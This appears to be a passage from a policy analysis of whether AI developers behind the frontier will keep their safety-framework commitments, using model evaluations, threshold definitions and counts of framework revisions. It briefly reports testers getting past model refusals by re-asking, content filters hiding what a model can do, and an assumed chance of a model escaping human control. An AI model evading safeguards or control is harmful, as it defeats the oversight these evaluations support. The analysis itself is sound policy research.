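The last term is negative while the leader is still below the threshold. In the invented example with a threshold at 65 points, the company trails the leader by 20 points every year, but its margin shrinks from 35 points to less than zero:

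| Year | Leader's score | Company's score | Distance behind the frontier | Leader's score minus threshold | Company's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | −15 | 35 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

As long as no leading model had reached a threshold, any weaker model had to be even further below it. This was no longer a safe inference after May 2025, when Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 as requiring its level 3 protections. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the classification indicated that the model could potentially help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has since made similar decisions about several of its models. Both companies acted partly as a precaution, so these decisions do not prove that the models had crossed a threshold. But a developer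 can now be well behind both companies and still have a model about as capable as one that either company decided needed extra safeguards.

Lagging behind the frontier may still keep a developer's models below a threshold that measures uplift over current tools, as Amazon's weapons threshold does. If rivals' models count as public tools, Amazon's models could keep improving without crossing it. A lag doesn't create this margin when the baseline is fixed, as OpenAI's is.

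### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments and is behind the frontier, has published evaluations of two models against its own thresholds. Besides the weapons threshold already described, its framework has one for hacking and one for automated AI research. A model reaches the hacking threshold when it can help a non-expert find and exploit valuable security flaws beyond what public tools and research allow. It reaches the research threshold when it can replace human researchers and fully automate work on frontier models that would pose severe risks.

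Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that the model, Amazon's most capable at the time, was below all three thresholds. The weapons result was the most worrying. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 questions about biology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this exploratory study that the model had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological weapons.

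The model seemed further from the thresholds in the other two domains. Nova Premier showed more knowledge of computer security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but was no better at solving forty practical hacking exercises. METR reviewed the model's attempts at six machine-learning engineering tasks and found that every solution was either broken or much worse than the reference solution.

Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer model, Nova 2.0 Lite, scored 29 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on the test, and Nova Premier had scored 30 percent.

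Outscoring experts does not place a model at the weapons threshold, because answering questions about a failed experiment is much easier than guiding a novice through a successful one. But Amazon could no longer use a poor score on this test as evidence that its model was safe, so it needed a study of what people could do with the model's help.

Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall weapons threshold. Nemesys also found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics.

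It is unclear how close the model came to the threshold for radiological weapons. Amazon's threshold has two conditions. The model must provide material uplift, and that uplift must enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The study found uplift in planning, which may satisfy part of the first condition but not the second. Krishna and colleagues state separately that the model was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but they don't do so for radiological weapons. They don't report how large the uplift was or how large it would have to be to cross the threshold, so outsiders can't calculate the margin from the study.

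In tests of hacking ability, Nova 2.0 Lite improved on its predecessors mostly in the easiest exercises. It often identified a security flaw but failed to turn it into a working attack. Amazon's testers also used it against realistic practice networks, first on its own and then with a person helping, and saw only marginal gains in one area, cloud security. They judged that it did not materially improve what a moderately skilled attacker could do.

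On AI research, METR agreed that the model was below the threshold. It based this mainly on transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon, along with information that helped it rule out severe elicitation failures. METR was therefore checking Amazon's reasoning more than measuring the model independently. Its conclusion is still easy to believe because the threshold is so high and the model was a long way from replacing a research team. In one task, the model had to repair a damaged language model, but it copied over a set of weights of the wrong size and did not find its mistake.

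These evaluations count against the claim that a developer behind the frontier complies trivially. Amazon's duty to withhold a model was never triggered, but its duty to test always applied, and testing led it to add safeguards that its threshold commitments did not yet require. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. Amazon was not in the index, but it had commissioned a large human uplift trial for a model behind the frontier.

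It is harder to say how much of this work Amazon would have done anyway. Krishna and colleagues present the tests as a requirement of the company's framework, which is some evidence that the framework prompted them. But Amazon, as a large seller of computing services, also has commercial reasons to test its models, and its employees wrote both reports. Amazon describes Nova 2 as a family of four models, but the published evaluation covers only Lite. The company promised reports on the others as they became generally available.

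### What weak elicitation could hide

A capability threshold is about what a model can do, so testers need to know whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because a safeguard stopped it. In one hacking exercise, Nova Premier outlined how to exploit a flaw in a Python program, but content filters stopped it before it produced the attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it left several other attacks unfinished because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. Amazon's security staff also cited the model's guardrails when they judged it safe.

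Working guardrails are good evidence that a product is safe to sell, but little evidence of how far the underlying model is below a capability threshold. Someone who stole the weights or bypassed the filters would have whatever ability the filters had been hiding. METR noticed that filters were active during some of the tests it reviewed, and recommended repeating those tests with safeguards switched off.

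A capable model can score low on a test because it refuses the task. Mistral reports that, for this reason, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test in which a model reproduces a real software vulnerability and then patches it. A tester who took those scores at face value would conclude that two of the world's strongest models could not do the task.

The same doubt applies to a weaker model's low score. Microsoft's documentation for *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), a small model for finding and fixing security flaws, lists scores of zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks. The zeros could mean that the model is far below the threshold. They could also result from its safety training, which included teaching it not to carry out offensive tasks, because Microsoft ran the benchmarks on the release version, after that training.

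Elicitation also covers ordinary choices about prompts and the number of attempts. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Chinese model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a custom prompt from its developer. A difference of that size hardly matters for a model far below a threshold, but it could decide whether a model near the threshold reaches it.

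METR similarly judged that better prompts or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to bring Nova Premier to the threshold for automated AI research, because the model's attempts had failed so badly. That confidence would not be justified for biological weapons, where Nemesys had already found one of the necessary capabilities. Weak elicitation is therefore most likely to change an evaluation's result in the domains where a developer most needs an accurate one.

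### Developers with no threshold result

In June 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it trained from scratch. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the model is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most of the benchmarks tested. In side-by-side comparisons by human raters, MAI-Thinking-1 won 49 percent of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and lost 45 percent, but it lost more often than it won against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

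Microsoft's internal testers ran more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios on the model over several turns of conversation, and its separate AI Red Team and outside vendors looked for further weaknesses. One of these exercises showed that the model gave harmful answers in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer that it refused to give in English, so Microsoft added training data to fix this.

None of that work estimates how far the model is below the thresholds. Microsoft AI places structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". The red-teamers tried to make the model break its rules, so a good result means that it refuses reliably but doesn't measure how dangerous it would be if it complied. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations and gives no rating on the company's four-level scale. Microsoft may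 have screened the model and decided that it needed no deeper assessment, but neither document reports such a decision.

Microsoft's cyber model received more relevant testing. The company measured leading indicators of dangerous ability, such as developing a complete attack, and had its own experts try to elicit more of that ability. An unnamed outside assessor found no problems of critical severity. Microsoft limits access to approved customers, but it does not state how the model rates against the company's thresholds.

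Meta, for comparison, does publish a rating. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* places the model within the company's "moderate or lower risk" threshold, based on targeted tests and existing safeguards. The rating applies to the model as deployed in Meta's own AI product, so it describes the risk that remains after safeguards. That risk could be low even if the model's capabilities alone would be alarming.

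Mistral's results cast more doubt on the assumption that these developers' models are far below the thresholds. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 ranks among the top five models in the world on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an outside measure of how well models find and fix security flaws. It scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on the test that other companies' models refused. It also solved 93 percent of Cybench, a set of forty hacking exercises. Amazon had used Cybench as evidence that Nova 2.0 Lite was below its hacking threshold, but a score as high as Mistral's can't be used that way.

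Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave selected security companies, partners and state authorities access to a version with looser restrictions and expanded hacking abilities. This is a better way to elicit dangerous abilities than testing behind filters. But unless Mistral had published a safety framework since June, the public had no threshold to judge the results against. The company argues that defenders need these abilities because they often have to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it. That benefit may justify the release, but it is not evidence that the model is far below a dangerous level.

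According to METR's comparison, Cohere's framework contains no capability thresholds, so no test can show how far its models are from reaching one. The same was true of MiniMax in December 2025, when it had no framework.

### Independent tests of open-weight models

Government testers such as CAISI can measure an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. Zhipu (now Z.ai) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any results for hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results for both. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

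GLM-5.2 was clearly behind the leaders in hacking. On ExploitBench, where models try to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to work on an attack.

CAISI's biology tests measured only how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. It answered more of them than the American models did. This is a reason for concern about its safeguards, but it doesn't show how far the model is below the thresholds for biological weapons, since detailed answers may be wrong.

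In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models seventy short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI chose to treat as High in cybersecurity.

Zhipu's model was thus significantly behind the best closed models, but on these tasks it roughly matched a model that OpenAI had decided to treat as over its threshold. If Zhipu had adopted OpenAI's threshold and applied it with the same caution, it would have had good reason to conclude that its own model was very close to the threshold. But Zhipu had published no threshold, and it released the model's weights, which lets users remove any safeguards it had included.

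This comparison has limits. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex its High rating only as a precaution. Performance on short tasks is also weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack, and in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. However, AISI believes it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

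DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are two Chinese developers behind the frontier that did not sign the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed worse than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Moonshot's models improved quickly. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the following July, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

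Kimi K3 was far behind on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could successfully attack a well-protected company.

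A model's average success rate can understate its danger because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Such a model would be far below a threshold based on average performance but would already meet one based on whether it can ever complete the attack.

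By December, an open-weight model had reached a level that only closed models had reached in the summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new, better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Anthropic has more capable models than Mythos 5.

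A measurement of a model's hacking ability is not the same as a stated margin below a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published frameworks, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for hacking "can be challenging". Still, these results affect how to interpret a record without breaches. In the earlier calculation, such a record was uninformative when q, the chance that a model had reached a threshold, was near zero. For hacking in 2026, an outsider can no longer assume that q is near zero just because a developer is behind. Good independent evidence on other dangers, above all biological weapons, is much scarcer.

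### Margins by developer

The table covers the Seoul signatories discussed above. For Zhipu it uses GLM-5.2, the model the governments tested, although Mistral's October comparisons include the newer GLM-5.3. For Cohere and MiniMax, the choice of model doesn't change the answer.

| Developer | Latest model with relevant evidence | Published threshold result | Who checked it | Can a margin be stated? |
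|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 | Below all three thresholds overall, with uplift in the radiological domain | Nemesys for weapons; METR for AI research, mainly using Amazon's results; Amazon itself for hacking | Not as a number. It looks wide for AI research and is uncertain for weapons |
| Microsoft | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, July 2026 | None in the model's documentation, nor in that of MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft's AI Red Team and an unnamed outside assessor examined the model, but Microsoft reports no rating | No |
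| Meta | Muse Spark Contemplating | "Moderate or lower risk" with safeguards in place | Meta | No, because the rating combines the model with its safeguards |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | No published framework as of June 2026 | Outside parties tested hacking ability, but with no public threshold | No, and strong hacking scores make a wide one doubtful |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | No published framework as of June 2026 | CAISI and AISI measured hacking ability | Not against a threshold of its own. Against OpenAI's for hacking, it may be close to zero |
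| Cohere | Any | No capability threshold in its framework as of December 2025 | There was no threshold to check against | No |
| MiniMax | Any | No published framework as of December 2025 | There was no threshold to check against | No |

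## Will the commitments bind when these developers catch up?

The margins above will shrink as developers improve their models. A commitment that requires nothing of a company today may require a great deal within a year or two, if the threshold stays the same and the company does not rewrite the commitment first.

### When a fixed threshold would take effect

If a leading developer reaches a given level of ability at time t, a developer L months behind reaches it at about t + L.

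Two leading developers first activated extra safeguards in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections on 22 May. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High in biology and chemistry. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this one could. OpenAI had given no earlier product that rating, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

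Estimates of L depend on which models researchers compare and which tests they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, whose weights are private, by an average of four months on this index. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the open-weight lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because developers may have trained their models on the public questions.

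| Lag | What it compares | Reaches Anthropic's May 2025 level | Reaches OpenAI's July 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Best open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| 7 months | Chinese and American models, average | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| 10 months | Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks, upper estimate | March 2026 | May 2026 |
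| 14 months | Chinese and American models, longest gap | July 2026 | September 2026 |

Even with the longest lag, both dates fall before December 2026. But these lags are for the strongest followers, and a smaller company could take much longer. If the hypothetical company lags by 18 months, it would have reached Anthropic's level in November 2026 and would reach OpenAI's in January 2027. Both leaders also acted as a precaution, perhaps before their models had crossed any threshold. A follower that waited for firmer evidence would act later than t + L.

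Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025, seven months after Claude Opus 4 came out, and it scored 144.6. The seven-month gap is approximate because the uncertainty around each score spans about nine or ten points.

Models with the same score also may not be equally able to help with weapons. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, well above Claude Opus 4, yet OpenAI did not apply its High rating until it released ChatGPT agent three months later. The two companies had different thresholds, and a product with more tools can do more than its underlying model. A follower could therefore match one leader's general ability without reaching the other's threshold.

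### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes a constant lag, but the lag has varied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle of open models catching up and falling behind. The open-weight Mixtral-8x7B gained ground on GPT-4 in December 2023, OpenAI then moved ahead with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o a year after Mixtral's release.

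Followers also have fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. That should lengthen the lag, although followers can make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of stronger models.

Most published lags give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, but t + L requires the time that followers will take to match a model just released. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months later. Nobody could know how long that gap would last until R1 appeared. An average of past lags also leaves out any recent advance that no follower has matched.

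AISI similarly warned that its estimate for hacking did not predict how soon the best open-weight models would match the large advances of April 2026. It found that these models had trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Moonshot has since matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, after about six months.

A developer may also catch up in some abilities before others. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leaders on key benchmarks. But in the British and American governments' simulated attack, it made much less progress on average than the best American models.

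The calculation is most reliable for hacking because testers have compared leaders and followers directly on it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity. Four months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed comparably on AISI's short tasks. The two activations in 2025 concerned biological and other weapons, and AISI cautions that its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities. The dates in the table are best read as a reason for followers to test their models for such abilities now.

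### Thresholds that move with other companies' models

The calculation doesn't work if a threshold measures danger relative to what is already available, because the threshold rises whenever another company releases a stronger model. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Microsoft considers how much a model helps beyond current tools, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon's thresholds for weapons and hacking require uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools".

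Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, which is unrelated to margin, the distance to a threshold. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, examined how companies use the concept. Their paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with a safety framework in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models.

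A follower could match a dangerous model and still not trigger its own commitment. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards if its model raises novices' success rate at planning a biological attack by at least 20 percentage points over the best available tool. Only 5 percent succeed with internet search, and 35 percent succeed with the company's new model. That 30-point gain would trigger the safeguards if internet search were the best available tool. But if a rival's available model already let 35 percent succeed, the gain would be zero and the safeguards would not be required.

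| Best tool already available | Success with that tool | Success with the company's model | Uplift | Must the company add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 5% | 35% | 30 points | Yes |
| A rival's equally capable model, with strong safeguards | 8% | 35% | 27 points | Yes |
| A rival's equally capable open-weight model, with safeguards removed | 33% | 35% | 2 points | No |

The company's model is equally dangerous in all three rows, but the amount of dangerous help people can already get differs. The second row also shows why a developer should compare its model with the help a rival's product actually gives. If the company looked only at the rival's underlying ability, it would conclude that its own model added nothing, and it could then release the model that is easiest for a criminal to use.

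Meta's original wording was especially lenient toward developers behind the frontier. A model met the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If an attacker had access to two equally capable models, neither met the test, because the attacker could use the other one instead. A company that only matched available models could therefore never have reached this threshold, however dangerous its models became.

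### The case for measuring marginal risk

It makes sense to compare a model with what people already have. Catastrophes are rare and depend on many things besides the model, so nobody can estimate the total risk well, but a controlled study can measure the difference a model makes. Restricting a model that adds no risk also burdens its users without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and note that European transport rules already require new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

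They object to using competitors as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it could relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

OpenAI and Anthropic had a different kind of clause from Microsoft and Amazon, one that let them weaken safeguards after a model had crossed a threshold if a competitor crossed it without similar protection. OpenAI may do so only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the competitor. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case, and promised to press the US government for regulation.

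To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to establish three things:

- the competitor's model really has the dangerous ability;
- its safeguards really are weaker;
- relaxing the company's own safeguards would not make the world much more dangerous.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually do this. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knew far more about that model than about any rival's. Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret. Even if a more dangerous model exists, criminals may not know about it or may find it hard to run, and the two models together may help them more than either would alone.

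Other dangers grow with the number of models. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent.

The first two steps are easier when the competitor's model is open-weight, because anyone can test it and users can remove its safeguards. Microsoft's comparison with such models is therefore easier to defend than a comparison with a closed model, but it still leaves out price. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. A follower's model may add no new ability and still let an attacker make about 45 times as many attempts with the same budget.

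Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose that 5 percent of novices succeed with internet search alone, and that four companies, one after another, release open-weight models with which 20, 35, 50 and 65 percent succeed. Each model raises the success rate by only 15 points over the best tool already available, so none triggers a duty that applies only at a 20-point increase. Yet the last model's success rate is 60 points higher than that of internet search. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company gives all its rivals a reason to relax their precautions at once.

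A relative threshold may accurately reflect how much harm one company's caution can prevent. But a follower's promise can then go indefinitely without restricting it, even as its models become more dangerous. A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this problem, though a company that uses one may have to restrict a model whose help people can already get elsewhere.

Meta has moved partly in that direction. In April 2026, it replaced its framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. A model that only matches its rivals could meet that test. For several hacking scenarios, Meta compares costs with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. However, the framework still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group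 can use existing AI models. Meta could therefore find little uplift from a model that would provide a great deal compared with having no AI.

### What the leaders did as their thresholds came near

The leading developers' record suggests which commitments companies keep once those commitments become burdensome. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's previous model did not need the stronger measures, but that the company started work on them because it expected that later models might.

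The protections included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so copying files as large as the weights would take a thief a long time. Another requires two people to authorize access to the weights. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added filters that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of material about weapons. Its tests suggested that the filters would greatly reduce successful jailbreaks and add only moderately to the cost of running the model.

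These were real changes in conduct, and Anthropic and OpenAI made them without proof that they had to. But each still sold its model, with safeguards, so their conduct in 2025 is not evidence that either would have withheld its model if the safeguards had failed.

The leaders also revised their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the clause about competitors on 15 April, three months before ChatGPT agent was released. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI was preparing to use the clause.

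In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its original policy allowed it to loosen restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Williams and colleagues date the broader clause about competitors to October 2024. Karnofsky felt pressure under the old policy to judge models safe. That pressure is an argument for dropping the pledge, because a rule that encourages biased measurements may be worse than a weaker one. It also suggests that the pledge lost support when it began to matter.

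Meta made its new thresholds easier to reach but softened the measures they trigger. In the summary of those measures, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" for a critical model, and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for a high-risk model. Meta still requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before it deploys either kind of model. It may continue developing a critical model only if it judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels".

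Meta promises to explain in the change log why it modifies its framework, but the log lists the changes and gives hardly any reasons. The only explanation in the main text is that updates reflect new technology and a better understanding of risk.

Unlike revisions that removed a promise to stop, Microsoft's February 2026 version still commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. Microsoft attributes the update to the EU's Code of Practice and the laws in New York and California. The company aligned the document's scope with those rules and added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks.

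### Counting the revisions

A few prominent changes could be misleading, so a systematic count is useful. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version still retrievable of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labeled versions.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a change log or announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

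Readers would often not learn what had changed from the company's own account. In the eight revisions that came with an account, the company did not say what had happened to the commitment for 252 of 392 material changes, or 64 percent. For 118 changes, or 30 percent of the total, it did not mention even the type of commitment.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict standard, companies made 70 percent of these changes silently, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

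The table shows seven of the revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 version to version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
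| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | The company published no account |

For most revisions, Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest. In its account of the changes, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments it had made on its own, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

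Google DeepMind's 2025 revision made one threshold less specific. The earlier text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new text refers only to "historical rates". Removing the number makes it harder for outsiders to establish that a model has reached the threshold.

The counts exaggerate the retreat in one respect, because the 306 changes leave out 173 entirely new commitments. If each of these counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework would fall from 75 to 48 percent. But the counts also give a lost promise to pause the same weight as a change to a reporting procedure.

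The coding also has limits. An AI system from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, made the first pass, and Zhu, who designed the codebook, was the only human coder. Other AI models agreed well on which changes were material but much less well on whether a company had announced them. Counting by framework section instead of by individual commitment lowers the strict rate from 64 to 49 percent. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

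Even so, the finding matters for the t + L calculation. If a company revises its framework once a year, at a time unrelated to the leaders' progress, a seven-month lag gives it a 7 in 12 chance of publishing a revision after the leaders reach a threshold but before the company does. It can then see how burdensome the safeguards are for the leaders and rewrite its own promise before that promise takes effect. If the company doesn't announce the change, outsiders may keep citing a promise that is no longer in the text.

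### How far the leaders' conduct predicts that of followers

Microsoft and Naver, the two companies in the table most clearly behind the frontier, weakened, removed or moved 20 commitments and strengthened 8. The 20 make up 71 percent of these changes, close to the figure for all the developers. Two companies are very little evidence, but they give no sign that followers preserve their commitments better than leaders do.

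Some safeguards should take less work for a follower, because the leaders have already worked out which filters help and have published part of what they learned. A developer behind the frontier can also act before its commitments require it, as Amazon did when it strengthened its filters after its Nova tests. If a company keeps its weights private and sells access through its own servers, the safeguards that the leaders activated in 2025 are a fairly good guide to what it could do.

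Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose the security staff and systems needed for level 3 protections cost $30 million a year. That would be 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 5 percent for the hypothetical company, which brings in $600 million. Followers also tend to compete on price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than the leading ones for many routine tasks. A filter that adds the same amount to the cost of each answer would take a much larger share of the lower price.

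The difference is greatest for companies that release their weights. Filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users all depend on control over access, which a developer loses when it releases the weights. Anthropic met its commitment by selling Claude Opus 4 with filters. If a Mistral model reached a similar threshold, the company might have to keep the weights private and give up its chosen way of releasing models.

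Some outside pressure may also not apply to these companies. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models did not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Followers with closed models will probably add filters when a clear threshold requires it, because the leaders did so and found the burden tolerable. They are less likely to keep a promise to halt. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and a follower can also argue that stopping would achieve little while better models are on sale. A promise to withhold open weights is probably the least secure, because keeping it would require the developer to give up the most and no leader's activation of safeguards in 2025 tested a similar promise.

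Zhipu faced a similar choice when it released the weights of GLM-5.2. But it had not published a threshold, so its decision does not show what a follower would do after promising in writing to withhold such a model.

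## How could an outsider assess adherence before a threshold is reached?

Outsiders can assess a developer while its models are still weak only if it names in advance a test result that would make it act, and then publishes how its models score. METR has drafted a policy that does this for developers behind the frontier. Microsoft, Magic, Naver and G42 have each written their own rules for deciding when a model needs serious testing.

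### Ceilings on cheap tests

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template with blanks for a company to fill in. It has a light set of duties that applies from the start and a fuller set that takes effect later. The light duties are enough as long as:

- the company's models score below a ceiling on every listed test of general ability, such as exam questions, mathematics and programming;
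- they score below a ceiling on every listed test related to a hazard, such as laboratory biology or finding software flaws;
- the company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

A single score that reaches its ceiling brings the fuller duties into force.

METR leaves the ceilings blank but gives reference scores to help companies choose them. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent. METR wants the hazard ceilings well below both kinds of score because such tests only approximate dangerous ability, so a company might have chosen 45 percent for ProtocolQA.

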